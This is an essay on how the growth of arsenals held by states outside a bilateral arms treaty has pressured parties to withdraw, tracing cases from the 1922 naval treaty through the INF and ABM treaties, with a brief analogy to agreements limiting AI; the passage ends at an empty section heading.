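# Growth of outside states' arsenals as a reason to leave bilateral arms treaties

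## How weapons outside a two-state treaty affect it

A bilateral arms treaty is an agreement in which two states limit or give up certain weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, conducted most of their nuclear arms control through such treaties. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted defences against long-range missiles. The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987) eliminated a class of ground-launched missiles, and the *New START Treaty* (2010) capped long-range nuclear forces. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, and New START expired in February 2026. Each time, part of the American case against the treaty concerned states that had never joined it, first North Korea and others with new missile programmes, and later China.

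Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how states make, interpret and end treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state, meaning one that has not joined it, without that state's consent. This is a basic rule of international law, and it means an outside state may build whatever the parties have given up. As it does so, the parties' obligations stay the same but become more burdensome, even though no state has broken a promise. A few leading states that agreed to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would face the same difficulty. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how such an agreement might end, Finke (2026) assumes that some states with a lesser but real capacity to build advanced systems would stay out.

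### Withdrawal, suspension and expiry

Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention, a party may leave a treaty only in the ways that the treaty or the convention provides. Ordinarily, under Article 54, a party may withdraw as the treaty allows, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no exit clause, a party may withdraw under Article 56 only if the parties meant to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and the party must give twelve months' notice. When a treaty has only two parties, the withdrawal of either one ends it.

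When a treaty is suspended, it stays in force, but one or both parties stop carrying out some or all of it. Article 57 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits this where the treaty provides for it or all parties agree, and other articles add grounds such as a serious violation. New START had no suspension article (Johnson, *Sealing Pandora's Box*, 2025), yet Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending its participation. The US State Department replied that the suspension was "legally invalid" and that Russia remained bound (*The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*, *American Journal of International Law*, 2023). Caroline Zisette notes in *Treaties in Limbo* (*Fordham International Law Journal*) that the convention sets no limit on how long a suspension may last, so a treaty can remain formally in force for years after inspections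 and data exchanges have stopped.

A government can also suspend a treaty and announce its withdrawal at the same time. The United States did so with the INF Treaty on 2 February 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The withdrawal took effect six months later. Suspension, if lawful, frees a party from its obligations in the meantime.

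A government that no longer wants a fixed-term treaty can let it expire without giving notice or a reason, which makes its motives harder to establish afterwards. The ABM and INF treaties were of unlimited duration, so a party had to act to leave them. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026), New START had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years, which the parties used in 2021.

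### The supreme interests clause

Most nuclear arms treaties that permit withdrawal do so in nearly the same words. A party may leave if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized its supreme interests". Withdrawal took effect six months after notice under the ABM and INF treaties and three months after notice under New START. All three required the departing party to state which events had led it to withdraw. The multilateral Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 contains the same clause. Its withdrawal article, reproduced in the European Society of International Law's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, requires three months' notice to the other parties and to the United Nations Security Council. The US–Russian Moscow Treaty of 2002, by contrast, let either side leave for any reason on three months' written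 notice.

Diplomats argued over a withdrawal clause in Moscow in July 1963, while negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, generally opposed the clause and feared its effect on public opinion. Lord Hailsham, for Britain, insisted that it refer to nuclear explosions, since the treaty was about tests. The State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19* records both positions. Officials in Washington objected to a looser Soviet wording, warning in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* that it would produce a "totally illusory arrangement subject to cancellation on 90 day notice". They wanted the American delegation to explain that a state's power to break a treaty when its supreme interests are in danger, which it always has, is different from a right to withdraw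 under the treaty's terms.

The negotiators were already discussing outside states. France had tested nuclear weapons but was not taking part in the talks. In *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23*, the chief American negotiator, Harriman, reported asking Gromyko whether it would help if the withdrawal article also expressed an expectation, or a hope, that other countries would join.

The departing party decides whether events are extraordinary enough to justify withdrawal. The jurist Egon Schwelb accepted that each state interprets the clause for itself but held that the decision "must nevertheless be made in good faith". *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* relies on this view to argue that general international law still limits the clause's use. Those limits are hard to enforce. North Korea left the NPT in January 2003, the first use of such a clause in a modern multilateral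 arms control agreement, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Many states still do not recognise that withdrawal, Finke notes, but their refusal did not bring North Korea back.

A party worried about an outside arsenal can easily invoke the treaty's exit clause, because new missiles in a third country are plainly related to the subject of a missile treaty. A government with other reasons for leaving can cite the same missiles. Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, a party that uses an exit clause must leave the whole treaty unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree. A state that leaves because it wants a few dozen missiles for one region therefore gives up inspections and every limit the treaty places on its partner. Article 68 softens this slightly by letting a party revoke its notice of withdrawal at any time before it takes effect, so the parties can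 bargain during the notice period.

### Breach and changed circumstances

The Vienna Convention provides two further grounds for exit, which apply even when a treaty doesn't mention them. The United States signed the convention in April 1970, and the president's message asking for approval is in the US Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971). The country has never ratified it, but governments still argue in the convention's terms.

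Article 60 allows a party to a bilateral treaty to end it, or suspend it in whole or in part, if the other party commits a material breach. A material breach is a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not permit, or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. An outside state cannot breach a treaty it has not joined, so its missile buildup gives neither party grounds to leave under Article 60. If a treaty partner commits a material breach while an outside state builds up its arsenal, as the United States said had happened before it left the INF Treaty, the breach can be the legal ground for leaving and the outside arsenal part of the motive.

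Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances, looks more promising for a state in this position, but its conditions are strict. It bars a party from invoking such a change unless the parties did not foresee it, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the effect of the change is "radically to transform the extent of obligations still ...". A state that caused the change by its own breach cannot invoke it.

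Finke thinks one likely case under Article 62 would be an outside state gaining a realistic chance to develop more advanced AI than the parties to an agreement limiting AI. The argument is plausible but has weak points. Negotiators who discuss outside states while drafting have foreseen them, so the more carefully they prepare for the problem, the weaker any later claim of surprise. An outside build-up also tends to affect how burdensome an obligation is more than its extent. For example, a state that promised to keep no more than 100 launchers is still bound by that limit.

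Delay weakens the case further. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party loses the right to invoke breach or changed circumstances if it learns of the facts and then accepts, by word or conduct, that the treaty continues. A government that keeps reaffirming a treaty for fifteen years while a neighbour of its treaty partner arms may therefore have little basis for invoking changed circumstances. Article 65 also requires written notice with reasons, normally at least three months for objections, and a search for a peaceful settlement if the other party objects. Using a supreme interests clause is simpler, and a party whose treaty has one will usually find it the safer route.

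### What an outside arsenal changes

An outside arsenal can strain a two-state treaty in three ways, depending on what the party would like to build in reply.

A treaty party may want the banned weapon itself, to match the outside state's. The clearest example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched ballistic missiles, which coast along an arc for most of their flight, and ground-launched cruise missiles, which fly under power and use lift like an aircraft. The ban covered "shorter-range" missiles, from 500 to 1,000 km, and "intermediate-range" missiles, above 1,000 and up to 5,500 km, together called INF-range missiles. Ground-launched ballistic missiles that fly farther than 5,500 km are intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which the treaty did not ban. It defined a new ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance to which its owner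 had tested it, and a cruise missile's as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out. The two parties could not own any INF-range missiles, but the treaty did not limit how many China could have. The parties could still use missiles launched from ships and aircraft to hit the same targets, though people disagreed about how well these substituted for the banned ones.

A party may instead want a defence that the treaty forbids, and this can strain the treaty even while the outside arsenal is still tiny. Article I of the ABM Treaty barred each side from defending its national territory against strategic ballistic missiles. The original text allowed two small sites, each with at most 100 interceptors, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one. The limits applied no matter whose missiles the defence was meant to stop, so a system built against a handful of North Korean missiles would have counted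 in the same way as one built against the Soviet force. This made sense because radars and interceptors that work against one attacker may be of some use against another.

A party may also want more of a weapon that the treaty limits because it now faces two rivals at once. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, by the treaty's counting rules, and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. When the United States and Russia set those limits, no other state had a comparable force. In 2022 the US Defense Department expected that by the 2030s the United States would for the first time face two major nuclear powers as potential adversaries. Whether that calls for a larger arsenal depends on what the arsenal is for. Johnson argues that the United States could deter both Russia and China within the New START limits. Someone who thinks American forces must equal the two combined will conclude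 that the United States needs more weapons than the treaty allowed.

### A hypothetical case with launchers

An invented example shows what leaving a treaty can and cannot do for a state that wants to match two other states combined. States A and B have a treaty that caps each at 100 missile launchers, and both have built up to the cap. State C is outside the treaty, and A wants to match B and C combined.

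At first, A and B each have 100 launchers under the treaty, and C has 5. A has 5 fewer than B and C combined, a shortfall it can tolerate. When C grows to 60 launchers, A's shortfall grows to 60, and A leaves the treaty to make up the difference. Its withdrawal also frees B, which builds up to 150. B and C now have 210 launchers between them, so A must build 110 more to match them, nearly twice the shortfall that led it to leave.

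| Situation | A | B | C | B and C together | A's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty in force, C small | 100 | 100 | 5 | 105 | 5 |
| Treaty in force, C larger | 100 | 100 | 60 | 160 | 60 |
| A leaves and adds 60, B adds 50 | 160 | 150 | 60 | 210 | 50 |
| A leaves and adds 110, B adds 50 | 210 | 150 | 60 | 210 | 0 |
| Joint cap of 130, both build up to it | 130 | 130 | 60 | 190 | 60 |

While A and B have equal forces, A's shortfall is the size of C's arsenal. After A leaves the treaty, the shortfall is C's arsenal plus whatever B adds, minus whatever A adds, so A gains only if it builds more than B. If A adds the 60 launchers it originally wanted, it ends up 50 short, which is hardly better than before, and it no longer has a treaty. B's reaction is uncertain. If B is short of money or factories, it might add very little, and leaving would then look much better for A.

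A and B could also stay in the treaty and agree on a higher cap. The ABM, INF and New START treaties all allowed amendments by agreement, and the 1974 protocol to the ABM Treaty revised a central limit. Some treaties also contain an escalator clause, which lets the parties raise their own limits when an outside state builds beyond a stated point. A higher cap keeps B under a limit that A can still check, but it does not automatically solve A's problem. If both parties build up to a new cap of 130, A is still 60 launchers short of B and C combined. To close the gap, B must leave some of its allowance unused or accept a lower cap than A's. B may well refuse, particularly if it also wants to match its two rivals combined. A and B can both do that only if C has no launchers, because A would need at least as many as B and C together, and B at least as many as A and C together.

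The example leaves out a good deal, including the quality of the weapons and the possibility that C speeds up its own programme once the other two start building. It does suggest what to ask about a real withdrawal:

- Did the treaty forbid something the party needed? Needing a weapon means more than wanting it, and the test is a military task that permitted weapons could not do.
- Were there alternatives to leaving, such as an amendment, a higher cap, a permitted weapon or an agreement that brought the outside state in?
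- What did leaving achieve? That depends on what the party went on to build, how the outside state responded, and what the treaty partner did with its own new freedom.

There is a good case that an outside state's arsenal caused a party to leave a treaty if the treaty blocked something the party needed to counter that arsenal and no alternative was available. If the party had a second grievance that would have been enough by itself, such as cheating by its partner, the arsenal was at most a contributing reason. There is most reason to suspect a pretext when a government cites an outside threat, leaves, and then builds nothing to counter it. Even that is not conclusive, since weapons programmes take years and later governments can cancel them.

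## Outside powers in earlier arms treaties, 1922 to 1987

Half a century before the ABM Treaty, governments were already trying to write treaties that could survive an outside build-up, starting with warships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships and battlecruisers of the five largest naval powers (the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy) to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. Under Article XXI (text held by the National Library of New Zealand), a party that thought a change in circumstances had "materially affected" its security could call the others to a conference. The conference could amend the treaty only by mutual agreement.

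### The escalator clause of 1930

The Washington treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and the navies kept competing in those classes. The five powers met in London in 1930 to limit these too. Italy wanted a fleet equal to France's, France refused, and only Britain, the United States and Japan accepted the tonnage limits in Part III of the new treaty. France and Italy signed the rest. Article 24, as transcribed in *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* on the naval history website NavWeaps, applied Part III only to the other three countries, so France and Italy were outside states on tonnage.

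Britain had the most reason to worry about this. The prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, told the House of Commons that the conference had really been two groups of three. Britain belonged to an ocean group with the United States and Japan and to a European group with France and Italy, and it "never could get security" from an agreement with the first group alone. According to Hansard (1930), the record of parliamentary debates, the Admiralty had until then regarded 70 cruisers as the minimum for safety. It accepted 50 for a strictly limited period, provided other powers met a matching standard.

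The three powers' solution was Article 21, which the New Zealand Herald editorial *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) later described as an afterthought, added when France and Italy stayed out. A party that thought new naval construction by a state outside Part III had materially affected its security would tell the other two how much extra tonnage it needed, in which categories of ship, and why. It could then make the increase, the other two could add a proportionate amount in the same categories, and all three would consult. The party claiming the increase was the only judge of whether it was necessary and did not need the others' consent.

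This was a much stronger right than the one in the Washington treaty. The Spectator (1930) observed that each of the three powers could now increase its navy indefinitely, and reported an early American complaint that the clause undermined the whole settlement on parity with Britain. Henry Stimson, the US secretary of state, defended the clause before a Senate committee. According to a report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, he argued that it put building "on the conscience of the Power concerned", which would have to announce publicly that its security was in danger, and that public opinion would discourage any government from doing that lightly. British ministers were vague about which fleets would count. When asked whether Britain would consider the French and Italian navies in combination, Philip Snowden replied that the clause would not be "aimed at any special fleet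 or combination of fleets" (Hansard, 1930).

Britain used the clause in July 1936, giving notice that it would keep 40,000 tons of over-age destroyers above its limit of 150,000 tons, as summarised in Papers Past's *Naval Strength*. The New Zealand Herald thought Britain had a strong case because European states outside the limits had begun or planned more than 70 submarines, there was an emergency in the Mediterranean, and Britain had only 27 new destroyers due to replace 117 nearing the end of their term.

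The United States then announced, "very reluctantly", that it would keep the same extra tonnage. Japan's destroyer limit was 105,500 tons, so a proportionate increase would have been about 28,000 tons. Japan also wanted to keep old submarines, which raised a legal difficulty because Britain had named only destroyers. Turner and Dooman, two State Department officials, recorded the American reply in December. The United States accepted that Japan was "the sole judge" of its own security, provided Japan invoked Article 21 itself, which the Japanese government said it was prepared to do. The quantities caused little concern. Bingham, the American ambassador in London, had already reported that the British did not find 15,598 tons of old Japanese submarines "very alarming".

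The clause worked as its drafters intended, but in easy conditions, since the ships were old ones that would otherwise have been scrapped and the tonnage limits were due to expire on 31 December 1936 anyway. The New Zealand Herald was more concerned about how the increases had spread. A British increase entitled the American and Japanese navies to increases of their own, whether or not Italian submarines threatened them, so a problem that began in the Mediterranean had reached the Pacific within weeks. The editorial suggested that the American and Japanese decisions had little to do with Europe and were probably caused by antagonism between the two countries.

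### Battleships and Japan, 1936 to 1938

By then Japan was itself becoming an outside state. It had given notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of a second London conference after failing to win equality with the British and American fleets. Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty that March. The treaty dropped the limits on total tonnage, restricted only the size and guns of individual ships, and required the parties to exchange information about what they were building.

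The drafters knew that Japan would have a large navy outside the treaty, and the simplest of their several provisions for this concerned guns. Article 4 (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*) lowered the maximum for battleships from 16 inches to 14. If any party to the Washington treaty failed to accept the lower figure by 1 April 1937, the maximum would return to 16 inches for everyone, without any party having to prove anything or accuse another. In 1937 the U.S. State Department appealed to the other naval powers to accept 14 inches, warning that President Roosevelt would soon have to decide on the guns for new American ships. Japan declined on 27 March, as the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, reported in Hansard (1937), and the limit rose to 16 inches.

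Under Article 25, if an outside state authorised, built or acquired a battleship, aircraft carrier or submarine that broke the treaty's limits, any party could depart from those limits as far as its security required. It first had to notify the others of exactly what it proposed and why, and the parties would then consult to try to keep the departures as small as possible. Unless they agreed otherwise, all of them were free to depart three months after the first notice. Article 26 covered other changes of circumstances. It released a party from its announced building programme for the year but, as worded, not from the limits on size and guns.

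Unlike the 1930 clause, Article 25 depended on a fact about the outside state that the state did not have to reveal. Reports reached London and Washington that Japan was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, and the Western governments asked Japan about them. Japan refused to answer on 12 February 1938. In its reply to the United States, reproduced on ibiblio, Japan argued that exchanging information would do nothing for fair disarmament unless quantity was also limited.

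In a telegram to London on 8 March, Hull (1938), the American secretary of state, privately admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that any outside state had a ship over the limit. The United States could show that Japan would not tell anyone what it was building. Hull thought Article 26 the safer legal ground, but soon agreed to use Article 25 if the other parties preferred it. In a second telegram, he proposed saying that Japan's refusal left the parties no alternative but to accept the reports. The British note similarly argued that Britain had to treat the reports as substantially correct because Japan had declined to give assurances that they were false, according to Papers Past's *Naval Force*. Japanese naval circles replied through a news agency that a country with an inferior navy could not do without secrecy.

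The parties then disagreed about how far to go. The United States wanted no upper limit on ships or guns. France feared that this would encourage the navies of continental Europe to build, and had said it would not use the clause unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons. Kennedy, by then the American ambassador, reported to Washington that at a meeting on 12 April the British had argued that any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none. The British were also in a hurry because separate agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union would require them to tell those governments what they intended to build.

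On 30 June 1938 the three governments signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons. The First Lord of the Admiralty, Duff Cooper, told Parliament that this was more than Britain had wanted but was the lowest figure the parties could agree on. He said Britain would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped other European powers would do the same (Hansard, 1938). Germany signed a similar protocol the same day, and Italy acceded to the three-power protocol in December (UK Parliament, *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936*, 1938).

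| Stage | Largest battleship gun | Largest battleship |
|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty, 1922 | 16 inches | 35,000 tons |
| London treaty as signed, March 1936 | 14 inches, if all the Washington parties agreed | 35,000 tons |
| After Japan's refusal, 1937 | 16 inches | 35,000 tons |
| Protocol of June 1938 | 16 inches | 45,000 tons |

The suspicion about Japan was correct but understated what Japan was building. Japan had begun the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, four months before Hull's telegram. The ship displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, far exceeding even the new ceiling. In this case, an outside state's weapon did cause the change. The parties adjusted the treaty and kept a common limit among themselves, although it did not restrain Japan. They had little time to find out how long the limit would last, since Britain and France were at war with Germany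 fourteen months later.

### Germany's share of the British fleet

Britain's agreement with Germany, by contrast, set a ratio that would hold whatever other powers built. In an exchange of letters on 18 June 1935, Germany promised that its fleet would never exceed 35% of the British Commonwealth's total naval tonnage. The Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935) records Germany's undertaking to keep to this ratio "in all circumstances". If "abnormal and exceptional construction" by others violently upset the general balance of naval forces, Germany could invite Britain to examine the situation with it, a right to consultation similar to that in the Washington treaty. Britain accepted this on the understanding that the ratio would stand unless both governments agreed to change it.

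When a treaty limits one country's fleet to a fraction of another's, the limit rises if the larger power builds ships against an outside rival. The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 limited Germany's fleet to 35 percent of Britain's tonnage. Britain needed ships against Japan as well as Germany, and for every 100 tons it built for the Pacific, Germany could add 35 tons in the North Sea without having to show that Japan threatened it.

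The agreement was looser about submarines. Germany could match the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage if its whole fleet stayed within the 35% limit, but it promised not to exceed 45% of that tonnage unless it judged that circumstances made this necessary. In that case, it had to give notice and hold a "friendly discussion". A side arrangement covered heavy cruisers, those with guns above 6.1 inches. Germany was entitled to five, but had offered to give up the fourth and fifth as long as no other power began building more.

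The Soviet Union was the outside state that first upset the cruiser arrangement, by announcing in 1937 that it would build heavy cruisers. That July Germany told Britain that it could no longer promise to forgo its last two heavy cruisers, though it would not build them yet. On 13 December 1938 Germany claimed the right to them by giving 8-inch guns to two cruisers then under construction, and on the same day it announced that it would raise its submarine tonnage to equal Britain's. Naval staff officers held the friendly discussion in Berlin on 30 December, but the only result was that Germany said the growth in submarines would be gradual.

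The German government did not justify either step by pointing to a particular rival. According to the Admiralty's spokesman in Hansard (1939), it said that in the present condition of international affairs it would no longer refrain from building up to what the agreement allowed. When an opposition member asked whether fear of the Soviet Union explained the whole change, the spokesman answered that the Germans had "informed us positively that they had no nation in mind". Papers Past's *Reasons for German Naval Activity* reported that a German newspaper had defended the German position by saying that Germany could not overlook the Soviet Union's 160 submarines. Soviet building may well have contributed to the decision on cruisers. The evidence that it contributed to the decision on submarines is a newspaper article, and the German government's own words count against that explanation.

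Germany denounced the agreement four months later, on 27 April 1939, and no longer based its case on ships. The German Government (1939) argued that the agreement had rested on the assumption that the two countries would never again fight each other. Britain was now giving guarantees to states that Germany might attack, and Germany said this "encirclement policy" had destroyed the basis of the agreement. Germany said it would still keep to the limits on the size and guns of individual ships that it had accepted in 1937. The British Government pointed out in its *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum* (1939) that the agreement was permanent and contained no right to leave. Apart from the submarine provision, only an abnormal build-up by other powers could have reopened it, and Germany neither claimed that there had been one nor asked for talks.

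### French tests and the moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The problem arose again with nuclear weapons, this time under fewer legal rules. In the autumn of 1958 the three states that then had nuclear weapons, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, stopped testing them while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. Each government had declared its own halt without a treaty, so there were no limits to adjust, no notice period and no clause about outside states. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. That December, President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume from the new year, though it would give notice first.

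France exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960 and had tested three more by the end of April 1961. It had never joined the moratorium, but the Soviet Union regarded it as one of the Western powers because it belonged to NATO, and argued that France's allies could benefit from what it learned. In the spring of 1961, Soviet negotiators in Geneva warned that further French tests would force their country to resume testing. The complaint was partly justified. Although nobody had broken a promise, the moratorium was lopsided because it bound the only nuclear power in the Soviet alliance while a NATO member went on testing.

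On 30 August the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. Its statement mentioned the French tests, but it also described at length Western military preparations and the crisis over Berlin, where East Germany had begun building the wall on 13 August. The government had made the decision weeks earlier. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled in his memoirs that Nikita Khrushchev told weapons scientists on 10 July that tests would resume in the autumn. Khrushchev said this was because the international situation was worsening and the Soviet Union had tested less than the United States. Sakharov objected, but Khrushchev dismissed his objection.

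The scale of the Soviet tests also suggests that France was a small part of the reason for them. The Soviet Union carried out more than fifty in about two months, including one of 50 megatons, the largest explosion ever set off. The largest French test had been about 70 kilotons, roughly one seven-hundredth of that. The Soviet series would have taken months to prepare, and it was plainly meant for an arms race with the United States. The French tests gave the Soviet government a respectable argument for testing, but it had other reasons, and the evidence of the July meeting suggests it would have tested even if France had not.

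### Why the test ban of 1963 survived

Two years later the same three powers agreed on the partial test ban, this time knowing that France would stay out and that China was preparing a bomb. Harriman's question to Gromyko about other countries joining reflected that knowledge. President Kennedy had also told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would consider some joint way of limiting China's programme, but Khrushchev would not take up the subject. Kennedy offered France help that would reduce its need for tests if it signed, and President de Gaulle publicly refused at the end of July 1963. China called the treaty a fraud.

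China exploded its first bomb, in the atmosphere, on 16 October 1964, a year and six days after the Partial Test Ban Treaty came into force. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. No party left the treaty, although it allowed withdrawal and a nuclear explosion by an outside state was an obvious reason to withdraw.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty survived nuclear testing by outside states mainly because it left its parties free to respond as they needed to. It allowed underground tests, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on to conduct hundreds of them, developing new warheads. Both were also far ahead of China. They already had hydrogen bombs, and the first Chinese test gave neither a military need that only an atmospheric test could meet. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported the treaty on condition that the government pursue a vigorous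 underground programme, keep its weapons laboratories strong and stay ready to resume testing in the atmosphere. That readiness let the United States wait to see what outsiders did, at little risk. But because the treaty allowed so much testing, it did much more for public health than for disarmament.

### A thin defence against China

The United States did respond to China's progress, but with missile defence, which no treaty yet covered. On 18 September 1967 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, announced that the United States would build a limited defence against ballistic missiles, soon known as Sentinel. He spent most of the speech arguing against missile defence. He said a "thick" system meant to stop a Soviet attack would cost perhaps $40 billion, and the Soviet Union could defeat it by adding missiles and warheads, leaving both countries poorer and no safer. Three months earlier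 he and President Johnson had made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, hoping to open talks on limiting such defences.

McNamara reasoned differently about China, which had tested a hydrogen bomb that June. The Pentagon expected it to have its first ICBMs in the early 1970s and a modest force a few years later. McNamara said China would be mad to attack the United States but might miscalculate. A thin missile defence costing about $5 billion could deal with a force that small, and China could not quickly overwhelm it. Still, he found only "marginal grounds" for thinking the system prudent, and he warned of pressure to expand it into the thick system he had just rejected.

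Many historians doubt that China was the real reason for the system. The Joint Chiefs and much of Congress wanted a defence against the Soviet Union, an election was a year away, and a system aimed at China let Johnson build a defence without openly starting an arms race with Moscow. McNamara's visible lack of enthusiasm is consistent with that view, and so are two later decisions. In 1969 President Nixon redesigned the system, under the name Safeguard, mainly to protect American missile silos from a Soviet attack, with defence against China as a secondary purpose. Three years later the United States signed the ABM Treaty, which ruled out a nationwide missile defence against any country.

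When the United States signed the ABM Treaty in 1972, China still had no missile that could reach the continental United States. China first tested one over its full range in 1980, years later than McNamara had expected. The Nixon administration chose a definite limit on Soviet defences over protection against a Chinese force that did not exist yet, and the choice looked sound for a long time. But McNamara's 1967 argument for a missile defence against China would apply equally well to any state with a few long-range missiles and leaders whom Washington did not trust.

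### Compensation for British and French missiles

The outside arsenals that concerned Moscow belonged mostly to allies of the United States. Britain and France each had nuclear missiles that could reach the Soviet Union, and neither took part in the Soviet–American talks of the 1970s and 1980s. The United States regarded these as the independent forces of sovereign countries, but Soviet planners saw them as additional missiles on the other side.

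In May 1972, alongside the ABM Treaty, the two superpowers signed an interim agreement that froze their long-range missile forces for five years. It allowed the United States up to 44 modern missile submarines with 710 launchers and the Soviet Union 62 with 950. On 17 May, during the negotiations, the Soviet delegation formally stated that it would accept a combined total of up to 50 submarines with 800 launchers for the United States and its NATO allies. The United States then had 41 with 656, which left nine submarines and 144 launchers for the allies. Britain and France had nine submarines in service, under construction or planned. The Soviet Union claimed the right to a corresponding increase if the allies went beyond what they had in service or under construction when the agreement was signed.

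This was an escalator clause that only one party had accepted. The American delegation replied a week later that it did not accept the validity of the Soviet considerations, and both governments signed without settling the matter. The Soviet Union could regard its higher submarine limit as already including some compensation, while the United States could deny having granted any. The disagreement was harmless as long as neither side had to act on it, and the Soviet Union never went above 62 submarines on this ground.

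British and French missiles did real damage to the American-Soviet talks on intermediate-range missiles in Europe, which began in November 1981. The Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads, in Europe, and NATO planned to station American missiles there in reply. In December 1982 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov offered to cut the SS-20s in Europe to 162, the combined number of British and French missiles, if the United States deployed none. Britain had 64 missiles on submarines, and France had 80 on submarines and 18 in silos in the south of the country. The United States refused to count them. It argued that it could not bargain away forces it did not control, that Britain and France kept them as a last resort for their own defence, and that the Soviet position amounted to claiming a right to be as strong as all other nuclear powers combined.

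That last objection was a real case of the problem in the invented launcher example. If the Soviet Union matched the United States, Britain and France combined, the United States would have to accept fewer missiles than the Soviet Union, and in this case none at all. The Soviet side answered that a warhead from a French submarine would do the same damage as one from an American launcher. Both arguments had some merit, but the talks had produced no agreement when the Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, as the first American missiles arrived.

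The Soviet Union wanted an allowance for the British and French arsenals in the west while remaining free to keep missiles facing China's in the east. It had more than a hundred SS-20s east of the Urals, facing China, Japan and American bases in the Pacific, and maintained that these had nothing to do with a European agreement. The United States wanted a worldwide limit because the missiles were mobile and could return to Europe in a crisis. Japan and China did not want an agreement that shifted the missiles toward them.

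At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped insisting that British and French missiles be counted. He also agreed to keep only 100 warheads on Soviet intermediate-range missiles in Asia, with the United States entitled to 100 on its own territory. In July 1987 he gave up the 100 as well. A complete ban was easier to verify than a small permitted force, and it meant the Americans could not put their 100 warheads in Alaska, within reach of the Soviet Far East. The last outside arsenal at issue was West Germany's 72 older Pershing missiles, which carried American warheads. Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised in August to dismantle them once the two superpowers had carried out their agreement, so the INF Treaty, signed that December, did not have to mention them.

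The Soviet Union could make these concessions because it still had around 10,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, many of which could hit targets in Britain, France or China. The INF Treaty removed one convenient way to hit those targets.

### How the answers compare

Adjusting the limits allowed the parties to respond to shipbuilding by outside states in 1936 and 1938 without leaving their treaties, even though the United States and Japan were already antagonists in 1936. Such adjustments need a trigger, and the triggers in the two versions of the escalator clause had opposite weaknesses. The 1930 clause let each party judge for itself when to invoke it, which made it easy to use but also open to abuse. The 1936 version required an actual ship over the limit, so Japan could obstruct it by not disclosing what it was building. The automatic change in gun size avoided both problems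 because it depended on a public act, the signing of the treaty by a certain date. That kind of trigger is possible only when the parties' concern is the outside state's refusal to join.

Claiming compensation is harder because it puts the treaty partner at a disadvantage. An escalator clause lets the partner expand its arsenal too, whereas in 1982 the Soviet Union asked the United States to have fewer missiles to offset weapons that Britain and France controlled. The two governments had avoided this problem in 1972 by agreeing on a vague formula. Ten years later the Soviet Union wanted an exact number, and they reached no agreement until it dropped the demand.

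The two longest-lasting agreements, the test ban and the INF Treaty, did not count outside states' forces. They lasted because those forces were small beside the parties' own, and because the parties could answer them with other permitted weapons or other ways of testing. This arrangement depended on the outside forces staying small, yet the INF Treaty was of unlimited duration.

Germany abandoned its tonnage limits in 1939 and the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, but neither case is good evidence that outside arsenals destroy agreements. Germany did not cite an outside arsenal when it left, and the one the Soviet Union cited was trivial compared with the Soviet response. Germany's relations with its main treaty partner had already collapsed, as had the Soviet Union's with its main rival.

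## Rogue-state missiles and the US exit from the ABM Treaty, 1995 to 2002

Robert McNamara based his 1967 proposal for a thin missile defence against China on a forecast of what China would build. Thirty years later, American politicians were arguing over similar forecasts for North Korea, Iran and Iraq, which the US government called rogue states. By then, the ABM Treaty barred the United States from defending its whole territory against long-range missiles. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the treaty.

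### What the treaty banned and allowed

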